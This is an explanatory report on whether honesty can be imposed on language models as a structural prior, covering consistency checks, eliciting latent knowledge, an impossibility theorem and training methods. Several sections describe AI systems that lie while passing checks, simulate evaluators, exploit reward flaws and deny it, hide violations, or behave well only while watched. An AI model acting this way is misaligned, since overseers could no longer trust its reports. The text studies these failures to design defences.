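# Can honesty be built into AI models the way convolutions build in translation invariance?

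## What a convolution builds in, and what an equivalent for honesty would need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. Usually many settings fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Whatever makes a learner favour some of these settings over others is its prior, or inductive bias. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, have an unusually clear inductive bias. They treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and they do not learn this from examples, because it holds for every setting of their weights.

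Language models, the networks behind chatbots, instead learn whatever honesty they have. Developers train a model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people, or other models standing in for people, rate highly. Honesty learned this way is a tendency that the rewards happened to favour, and different rewards or an unfamiliar situation could undo it. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to impose honesty, or related properties such as consistency and acceptance of shutdown, through the structure of the model or its training. How far the comparison with convolutions holds depends on what a convolution builds in.

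### The convolution as a prior

Let f be the function that a network computes and T a transformation of its input, such as moving an image one pixel to the right. The function is invariant to T if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, so that f(Tx) = Tf(x). The function also counts as equivariant if the output changes by a different transformation T′, so that f(Tx) = T′f(x), as long as the designer knows T′ in advance.

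A filter with the two weights −1 and 1 slides along a signal and at each step subtracts the left value from the right one. For the signal 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, the output is 0, 3, 0, −3, 0, 0, 0, which marks the two edges of the bump. If the bump moves one place to the right, giving 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, the output becomes 0, 0, 3, 0, −3, 0, 0, which is the old output moved one place to the right. This is equivariance, and it holds because the filter uses the same two weights at every position, though it can fail at the borders, where part of a pattern is cut off. If a further step keeps only the largest value, the result is 3 both times, which is invariance. Convolutional networks contain such steps, called pooling, but they usually pool over small neighbourhoods, so they are only approximately invariant, and only to small shifts.

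A dense layer doesn't share weights this way. Each output has its own weight for every input, so our eight-value signal would need 56 weights where the filter needs two. The dense layer could learn to detect edges, but it would have to learn this separately for each position, so training on a bump on the left would not teach it to detect the edges of a bump on the right. The gap in weights grows quickly with input size. A dense layer that maps a 28 by 28 pixel image (784 values) to another of the same size has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, while a single 3 by 3 filter has 9.

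Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the chapter *Convolutional Networks* of their textbook *Deep Learning*, describe the convolution as a dense layer with an "infinitely strong prior" over its weights. A weak prior is a spread-out probability distribution that the data can easily shift. An infinitely strong prior gives some settings of the weights zero probability, however much the data supports them. Here the prior rules out every setting except those in which each unit has the same weights as its neighbour, shifted by one, and zeros everywhere outside a small window. This makes translation equivariance a hard constraint, one that no setting of the layer's weights can violate. A soft constraint is only encouraged during training, for instance by a penalty for breaking it, so the trained network may still break it.

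One can test what the prior contributes by scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way and training again. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, does this with LeNet, an early convolutional network. A dense network is just as accurate on scrambled images, since nothing in its structure marks two pixels as neighbours. Any accuracy the convolutional network loses is accuracy it had gained from its assumption about space.

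That assumption can also be wrong. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville give the example of photographs cropped to centre on a face, where it makes sense to look for eyebrows at the top of the image and a chin at the bottom. Sharing weights across positions is then a mistake, and because the constraint is hard, training on more faces can't correct it. Convolution also doesn't build in invariance to rotation or changes of scale.

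### Where a prior can go

A designer can put a prior in the training objective or the data as well as in the architecture. To encourage translation invariance through the objective, the designer can add shifted copies of each training image under the same label (data augmentation), or penalise the network whenever its answers to an image and to the shifted copy differ. Both methods give soft constraints. To put a prior in the data, the designer chooses what the model learns from.

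Data can matter more than architecture. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied mechanisms that let a network handle a symbol by its role and not just its identity. When the vocabulary was small and the training data tied particular tokens closely to particular roles, networks failed a test with the roles reversed. Their accuracy recovered with a larger vocabulary. The experiments also removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer (the standard architecture for language models) that seemed relevant to the skill, and tried a much plainer kind of network. The architecture did not determine whether the mechanisms emerged.

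*Alignment Pretraining*, by Cam, Radmard and colleagues, comes closer to the properties at issue here. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. Filtering out most of that text lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, as did adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI. Later training for helpfulness and safety shrank these differences, but harmless fine-tuning after that moved the models back towards their earlier rates. The data therefore had a lasting effect on the models' behaviour, but fell far short of guaranteeing that they would be aligned.

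Nobody has a general recipe for turning a property one wants into a prior. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists the translation of desired biases into architectures, optimisers and starting weights as a task for future work, and describes the present matching of architectures to data as largely trial and error. Convolution is an exception, and it seems to be one because translation is such a convenient transformation. Three things make it so:

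1. The designer knows the transformation exactly and can write it down.
2. The designer can apply it to any input.
3. It leaves the right answer unchanged, or changes it in a way the designer can state beforehand. A cat two pixels to the left is still a cat.

### Honesty, truthfulness, consistency, corrigibility

Honesty means saying what one believes, which for a model means producing output that matches its internal estimate. Truthfulness means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave, uses "truthful" for a model that sincerely asserts only what it believes, which this report calls honesty. Anthropic also limits the requirement to sincere assertions. A model that writes a persuasive essay on request or plays a character is not lying, because both sides know that the words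 do not express its own view.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. They find a model's belief by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms, and compare it with what the model says when it has a reason to say something false, such as when drafting a press statement for a client. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the same kind of test to other models. Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct scored higher for honesty than for accuracy (60% and 50%), while Llama-3.1-8b-instruct scored lower (56% and 64%). These models are old by now, and their exact scores are a poor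 guide to current ones. But the results do show that honesty and accuracy are separate properties, and that a method which improves one may leave the other unchanged.

Consistency means that answers to related questions fit together, so a model gives the same answer to a rephrased question and the opposite answer to a negated one. Corrigibility means not resisting correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for a system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the original idea also included not deceiving the operators and repairing safety measures that break. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025)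 notes that techniques for removing an agent's incentives around shutdown do not ensure honesty, and gives truthfulness a separate term in the agent's objective.

Of these four, consistency is best suited to being built in the way convolutions build in translation invariance, because it is already defined over pairs of inputs. Truthfulness is poorly suited, because invariance doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Rewording a question doesn't change the facts, so a truthful model will be invariant to rewording, but so will a model that gives the same false answer every time.

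Corrigibility looks more promising, at least in a toy model with one shutdown button. There, one can ask that the agent act the same whether or not the button is about to be pressed, and the designer knows this transformation and can apply it. For a deployed system, correction might arrive as a message, a retraining run or a revoked password, and no single transformation T covers them all. The right response also varies, so *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates the requirement relative to specified circumstances. For example, Anthropic does not want Claude to support oversight by someone who has stolen its weights.

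### Candidate transformations for honesty

For honesty, an obvious candidate for the equivalent of a shift is the user's stated opinion. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a factual question, an honest model should answer as before. Models often change their answer to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases caused by cues, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. In five families of models, each bias had its own direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The direction detected the bias in held-out data, with average scores between 0.69 and 0.82 per model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and subtracting it from the activations affected which answer the model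 chose.

But the seven cues are only the ones somebody thought of. Users also convey opinions through tone, leading questions and what they leave out, and a designer cannot write all of this down as one transformation. A user's opinion can also change what the right answer is. "I think it's B" is weak evidence from a stranger but fairly good evidence from the engineer who built the thing. Ren and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote their prompts. They excluded any prompt containing a claim of new evidence, because it might change what the model believes and not just what it says.

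Another candidate is invariance to who is asking. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline with a language model to build about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public datasets. The prompts in each pair differ only in the race or gender they mention. The researchers then had to sort the pairs into those where the answer should stay the same, those where it should change and those where either would do. They call the claims behind this sorting contestable, and chose not to release their evaluation rubrics to avoid presenting them as ground truth. The same problem arises when the right response depends on the asker's profession. Anthropic says a doctor's question about maximum doses may deserve a different response from a stranger's, but warns that people will pretend to be doctors.

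Even for the pairs that should get the same answer, "the same" was hard to define. An image classifier outputs labels, which either match or don't, but two paragraphs of advice can differ in every word and agree in substance. Demir and colleagues write the requirement in terms of a function H that extracts a response's conclusions, assumptions and tone, but concede that H has no general form for open-ended text. They tried four substitutes as training objectives. All four slowed the growth of bias during training for helpfulness but none prevented it, as one should expect of soft constraints that compete with another objective.

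The right answer clearly does not depend on whether the model is being tested, and Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it. The difficulty here is knowing and applying the transformation. If a test prompt and a real prompt are identical, the model automatically treats them alike, so there is no invariance to impose. If they differ, the relevant T is whatever difference the model uses to tell them apart, and the designer does not know what that is. Ren and colleagues avoided names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe" on the grounds that these make a prompt look like a test, but these are only two of an unknown number of giveaways.

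Negation is the closest analogue to translation. If a model assigns probability p to a statement, it should assign 1 − p to the statement's negation, and this rule follows from logic. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) gives a version for three labels, in which TRUE becomes FALSE, FALSE becomes TRUE, and UNKNOWN stays UNKNOWN. Language models can violate the rule when asked about the two statements separately. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which LLaMa-2 70b, a model from 2023, answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

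*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* imposes the rule as a hard constraint on the final answer, which shows that at least this much is enforceable. But the rule doesn't apply to a plan, a poem or a page of advice, because these have no negation. It is also easy to satisfy, since a system that answers UNKNOWN to everything never breaks it.

### The consistent liar

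A deeper problem with all of these candidates is that honesty is a relation between a model's outputs and its beliefs, and the beliefs are neither inputs nor outputs. Two models could give exactly the same answer to every possible question even though only one believes its answers. Any symmetry of the form f(Tx) = T′f(x) would hold for both or fail for both, because they compute the same f. So honesty can't consist in any such symmetry or set of symmetries.

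One might object that belief is just behaviour, so two such models could not differ in what they believe. The objection has some merit if behaviour includes more than answers. A model that calls a piece of code safe but avoids running it in its own work reveals that it doesn't believe what it said. But the evidence here is a mismatch between words and actions, and checking for it requires some account of what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a similar point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They note that true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, so we can't tell which aim a model has just from its use of a belief. They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, and look for them in the activations.

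Suppose a model believes a statement with probability p but always reports 1 − p. It believes the negation with probability 1 − p, so it reports p for the negation. If p is 0.9, it reports 0.1 for the statement and 0.9 for the negation. The two reports sum to 1, so the model passes a check for consistency under negation. If rewording the statement or adding the user's opinion doesn't change the model's belief, it doesn't change the report either. The model can therefore pass checks for negation, rewording and sycophancy while misreporting nearly everything it believes.

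Other dishonest reporters pass the same check. Let s(p) be the probability a model reports for a claim when it believes the claim has probability p. Negation consistency requires only that s(1 − p) = 1 − s(p). A model satisfies this if it always reports 0.5, or if it claims 99% confidence in whichever side seems more likely.

Stricter logical checks catch a model that simply inverts its beliefs, reporting 1 − p for any statement it believes with probability p. Suppose it believes two independent statements, A and B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and therefore "A and B" with probability 0.72. It reports 0.1, 0.2 and 0.28, which is incoherent because "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. It also has to reject every tautology and accept every contradiction. In *Denial Logic*, Lengyel and St-Pierre (2012) developed a formal system for a related case, an agent whose justified beliefs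 are all false, and found that such an agent cannot believe tautologies but can believe contradictions.

A more careful liar escapes this too, by answering as if some other possible world were the real one. Its answers are coherent, so they pass every test of logic and probability. Ten logically independent yes-or-no statements allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete and consistent sets of answers, and a model with firm beliefs holds only one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein give more ordinary examples of properties that are coherent in much the same way as truth, such as what most Westerners believe. They conclude that coherence is too weak to identify belief, and adding more statements does not obviously help.

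Inverted answers are easy to produce. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the correct answer. By Anthropic's standard, answering this way is not lying, since the user asked for it. The researchers had already found a direction in the model's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. After the instruction and a few examples, the two groups swapped sides along that direction. The researchers then fitted a new direction that did not reverse on opposite day. Over a long conversation about the model's consciousness and another about chakras, the new direction still reversed for questions on those topics, but mostly not for questions about basic science.

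This complicates the claim that honesty at least requires consistency. Let b(x) be what a model believes when it reads the prompt x. An honest model outputs f(x) = b(x), so its answers are invariant to a change in the prompt only if its beliefs are. If a long conversation changes what Gemma 3 believes, an honest Gemma 3 would change its answers too. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be playing a role that the conversation sets up, and it is hard to know which description is right.

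A model must be somewhat consistent to have a belief it can report. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when a model's neutral answers contradict each other, and in those cases they do not count what it says under pressure as a lie. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) suggests saying that a model "has beliefs" about a set of claims when the probabilities read from its internal state come close to obeying the rules of probability. A model can be unsure and still have a belief, such as a steady 50% on a coin flip. If a model with stable, coherent beliefs gives two answers that contradict each other, at least one of them is not what it believes. Consistency checks can therefore expose some dishonesty, but passing them is only weak evidence of honesty.

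Whether language models are coherent enough for this is disputed. Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that models learn from incoherent text and compute probabilities for the next word, not for propositions. Suppose a model can be said to believe a statement with probability 0.7 and its negation with probability 0.5. Its honest reports would be 0.7 and 0.5. Training it to report 0.6 and 0.4 would make the reports consistent, but neither would match what the model believes unless the training also changed its underlying estimates.

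## Why correct feedback does not settle whether a model is honest

If passing consistency checks is only weak evidence of honesty, a developer could instead ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and reward the right ones. This is a reasonable way to train a capable model to report what it believes, since doing so will usually earn the most reward. But an honest model and a dishonest one can earn the same reward on every question that can be checked and give different answers to the rest. Whether training produces the honest one then depends on the learner's prior, so a developer has reason to want a prior for honesty even if the feedback contains no errors.

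### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine a high-security building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's sensors and actuators. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it expects to follow. The system searches over many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

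Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted footage looks just as good. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, for instance because a weak AI ran the vault and any tampering was crude. They then rely on it when they are unsure.

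Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching description. The human simulator ignores those variables and reports what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude.

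The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training cases. When people can't detect the tampering, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Better training data can rule out some dishonest reporters, but not all. Someone who tampers with the vault on purpose can label the result correctly even when an observer would miss the tampering. This catches a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough person who checks for every trick a human could think of. AI assistants might teach people more, so they can label more questions. However, training a network may uncover some facts more efficiently than any process people can follow. If the predictor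 has learned something that even the best-informed people do not know, a reporter that simulates those people can still score perfectly in training.

### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty on the reporter's structure. Training would minimise

L(r) + λR(r),

where L(r) is the error of reporter r on the training questions, R(r) is the penalty and λ sets its weight. If the two reporters have the same error, the one with the lower penalty wins. For each penalty, Christiano and colleagues look for a plausible case in which the human simulator wins, and they count one such case as a defeat. This is a demanding standard, and a penalty that fails it might still work in practice.

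A penalty on complexity can favour the wrong reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, but its complexity doesn't depend on the predictor. The direct translator only has to locate some human concepts in the predictor, but it becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents a room as rigid bodies, counting the people in it may be easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer makes the translation longer. At some point the translation is more complex than the model of human reasoning, and the penalty favours the human simulator.

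**Computation time.** To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion, whereas the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The predictor's size matters here too, because reading the answer off a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take longer than simulating a person. Adding training questions that require very hard reasoning could make simulation slower, but some of these would be too hard for the predictor as well. For example, neither reporter can read a well-encrypted message, so asking about one doesn't help the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a better-designed dataset would work.

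One could penalize a reporter for depending on downstream variables by counting all the computation behind the variables it reads. This should favor the direct translator, which can read the diamond's location before the predictor finishes by computing the footage. If a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator must wait to learn whether the footage will reveal it. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will take the diamond only if nobody can tell. Then what people will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond will stay, or that people will think it is safe, can answer sooner than an honest one.

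**Working with too many predictors.** The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, while the human simulator uses only the footage. One could therefore penalise a reporter for working with many predictors. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of the intended predictor and outputting nonsense with any other. The description would add little complexity if the predictor were simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms under a few physical laws.

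**Inconsistency across inputs.** People could compare the reporter's answers in two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering, and suspect a reporter that mentions only the obvious tampering. This would catch a human simulator that treats each input separately, but not a reporter whose answers are chosen to pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. The coherent liar described in the previous section supports this suspicion. They are much less sure that the strategy would be easy to compute, and think some check might make it require far more computation than translating honestly. If so, consistency checks could favour honesty, though they could not prove it.

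The group later ran a prize competition for further ideas. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a counterexample to proposals that test for a human simulator with extra tasks that involve predicting people. The simulator's model of people could be scrambled. It would then do badly on the extra tasks, and unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, the scrambled version can be too.

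None of this shows that real networks become human simulators. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case.

### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about the ambiguity between these reporters. They use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what influences what. Besides ordinary variables, the diagrams contain decisions, which an agent makes, and utilities, which score the outcome. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

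The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and a question Q, and gives an answer D, which earns a score U. Sunshine, Y, influences the measurements, but neither the weather reporter nor its developers observe it. The diagram therefore has arrows from Y to the measurements and from the measurements to D, but none from Y to U. The developers can check an answer about temperature against the measured value, but they have no such check for an answer about sunshine.

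The environment can also change. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country, where temperatures average 20°C instead of 10°C. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every possible change, where a policy is a rule for choosing an answer from what the agent observes. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected score under every change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the score depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable agent that learns of the fault will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

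They define an honest answer as the agent's best guess. Let Pr_A be the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. The answer y is honest if

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′,

and truthful if Y really is y. They prove that the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and whose observations suffice to determine the answer. Here they build on an earlier result, that robustly capable agents must have learned the causal structure of their environment. For such agents, rewarding the truth does reward honesty. What remains is whether the honesty carries over to situations outside training.

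Friedl and colleagues also consider an evaluator who judges the agent's answers. If the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, they can reward dishonesty even within training. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a piece of code is faulty, but 80% sure that the evaluator will call it correct. If the agent gets 1 point for matching the evaluator and 0 otherwise, answering "correct" scores 0.8 on average, while the honest answer, "faulty", scores 0.2. Friedl and colleagues prove that with predictable mistakes of this kind, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator instead gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, the honest answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average.

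The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. It has four conditions:

1. The score rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator's best guess is always right in training.
3. It is wrong in at least one possible situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

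Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator reports what the evaluator would conclude, and it is called a human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

The proof compares two scoring rules. One awards one point for the answer most likely to be true, and the other awards one point for the answer the evaluator would give. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are optimal under both rules there. An agent that is optimal under the evaluator's rule in every situation, including those outside training, gets the top score in training, so by the fourth condition training may produce it. If this agent is later shown code with a fault too subtle for the evaluator to notice, it will call the code correct even if it has found the fault.

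The proof is short because the fourth condition assumes that training could produce any top-scoring agent, so a single dishonest one is enough to prove the result. The theorem shows that training is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but it gives no probability of a dishonest one, which could be one in two or one in a million.

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem is slightly narrower, because it covers only training algorithms that are indifferent between honest agents and equally capable dishonest ones. An algorithm that favours the honest agents falls outside it, even if its feedback depends only on behaviour. Convolution is a precedent for building in such a preference, since it rules out networks that the training data alone would allow. The theorem leaves open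 whether a prior could exclude evaluation simulators in the same way.

Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is. The agent and the developers share the same set of variables, so nobody has to translate between different concepts, and every question is about the value of one variable. Relaxing these assumptions is unlikely to make correct feedback enough to settle whether a model is honest. Friedl and colleagues say the result also applies to systems that are not agents, such as the proposed Scientist AI.

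Economists and statisticians can reward honest forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters maximise their expected payment by stating the probabilities they believe. But this works only if someone eventually observes the outcome and the forecasters want the payment. As Friedl and colleagues point out, a deployed model may receive no reward for its answers, so it has to be honest without one.

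The theorem also leaves room for methods that use a model's internals. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a fault for study. This one was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and to deny doing so. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights to act as an honest reviewer with access to the model's internal states. These weights are off while the model answers and on when it reviews the answer. The best version correctly judged 96% of responses, averaged over those with and without the fault. The ordinary Llama model, reviewing the same responses from outside, correctly judged 72%, and the faulty model without the extra weights never admitted exploiting the flaws.

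This suggests that access to a model's internals helps, but does not remove the ambiguity by itself. The SmartVault's reporter can also read the predictor's internals, and it can still become a human simulator. Dietz and colleagues trained their reviewer on examples labelled by another model, so its honesty about things the labeller could not have known still depends on how it generalises. For the theorem not to apply, the training has to use the internals to tell honest models from dishonest ones. A lie detector might do this, but if it becomes part of the reward, training also favours lies that the detector misses.

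### What decides between equally rewarded models

For neural networks, the best-known candidate is a preference for simple functions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and corrected some of their errors. The strong model may have already had a clear concept of the right answer, which would make the truth simpler to fit than the weaker model's mistakes. But the strong model copied other errors, and the paper notes that some bad rules, such as "agree with the user", are also simple.

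One exact simplicity prior gives each program of ℓ bits a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so a program 10 bits shorter than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight. A reporter can reuse the existing network, so only what it adds to that network counts toward its length. The SmartVault's predictor might have no model of human judgement to reuse, but a language model is trained on human writing and already predicts what people would say. It may also represent what is true. The direct translator and the human simulator could therefore both be small additions to a language model, and nobody knows which is smaller.

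A speed prior favours programs that run quickly, so it should count against a liar that works out the truth and then invents a convincing alternative. A human simulator never has to work out the truth, so a speed prior does not necessarily rule it out.

A simplicity prior favors short programs, and in theory the shortest good predictor may begin by setting up a better prior than the one that selected it. Suppose programs are written in a language that needs every character repeated ten times, so a good 100-character predictor takes 1,000 characters. If an interpreter for a better language takes 300 characters, the interpreter plus the original 100 characters takes only 400. More troublingly, the short program could be an agent that reasons well about what to predict because accurate predictions serve some goal of its own. It would predict well for as long as somebody checked, but might behave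 quite differently afterwards. One remedy would be to start the learner with a prior good enough that such an agent has no advantage. It is unclear how far any of this applies to real networks.

More is known about the effect of training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the earlier example of a prior in the data, Tice and colleagues tested their models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The topics included deception and sycophancy. They had generated synthetic documents about AI systems in similar situations for one group of scenarios and held out the other group.

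| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with related documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the text. All the models then went through the same training for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining. The documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

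These are large effects, but the test measures which of two described actions a small model picks, not whether its statements match its beliefs. A model trained on thousands of accounts of honest AI systems has learned what people expect an honest AI system to say. On a question whose answer nobody can check, it might still give the answer a human reader would expect.

The effects of the text were also hard to predict. After the later training, the model that had been trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.

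### What rewards for honesty achieve

Developers can also reward honesty separately from the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which a model gives its normal answer and then a confession, a separate account of whether it did what it was asked. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty. Admitting that it cheated on a test raises that reward and doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, so the model has no obvious incentive to hide what it did.

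In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confession training to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and still keep the proceeds of his wrongdoing. They argue that models are less likely to find ways to cheat the confession reward than the ordinary one (quoted in Willison, 2026). They hypothesize that this training will make confessions as honest as possible.

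In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, so the fraction of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That fraction would be one in ten if the model misbehaved in 44% of cases, and half if it misbehaved in 8.8%.

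Confessions usefully remove a reason to lie, but a judge must still decide whether a confession is honest. In a test built around a known temptation, the judge may have a good idea of what the model did. In other cases, a model that confesses everything would earn the same reward as one that confesses only what the judge could discover.

Harris and colleagues accept that feedback will be flawed and tell the model how flawed the feedback is. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt describes the evaluator. When the model is used after training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training.

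The researchers tested this on sycophancy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was right. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point and agreeing earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing earned more whenever s was above 1. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, which corresponded to s, and the researchers set that suggestibility to zero at test time.

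The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after the same training without descriptions and 47.6% with descriptions assigned at random. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The nine training runs differed only in their random seed, but the model learned to use the description in six of them and stayed about as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

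In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model gave even-handed responses to 64.8% of paired political prompts, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

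A model trained this way becomes a kind of evaluation simulator, giving the answer that the described evaluator would reward. If that evaluator is described as knowing everything, the model might report what it believes is true, which would be honest, or it might report what people imagine such an evaluator would conclude. Its answers to one-digit sums can't show which it is doing, because people know all the correct answers, so both would give the same result.

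## Constraints built into the network itself

A convolution rules out some functions before training starts, regardless of the data. A language model's architecture can enforce a few properties that matter for alignment in the same way.

### An output that respects negation

A simple example is the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Suppose a network computes a score s(x), which can be any number, for each statement x. Write ¬x for the negation of x, and let the model report

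p(x) = σ(s(x) − s(¬x)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. For the negation, the two scores swap places, so p(¬x) = σ(s(¬x) − s(x)). Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z, the two reports always sum to 1.

Suppose the network gives "The bridge is safe" a score of 2 and "The bridge is not safe" a score of 0.5. The model outputs σ(2 − 0.5) = 0.82 for the first and σ(0.5 − 2) = 0.18 for the second. Applying the sigmoid to each score separately would give 0.88 and 0.62, which sum to 1.50.

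The proof doesn't depend on how the network computes s, so the rule holds even for a network with random weights, and fine-tuning can't undo it. But the proof does require a procedure that can negate any statement and that returns the original text when applied twice. If negating "The bridge is not safe" gives "It is not the case that the bridge is not safe" instead of "The bridge is safe", the model compares the wrong pair of scores and the guarantee fails. "The bridge is unsafe" is a separate statement with its own score, and the rule doesn't link its probability to that of "The bridge is safe" or "The bridge is not safe".

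The rule also doesn't ensure that p is the model's belief. If s just counts words, "The bridge is safe" scores 4 and its negation scores 5, so the model outputs 0.27 and 0.73. These sum to 1 but don't depend on whether the bridge is safe. Changing the sign of s in an honest model produces the consistent liar described earlier.

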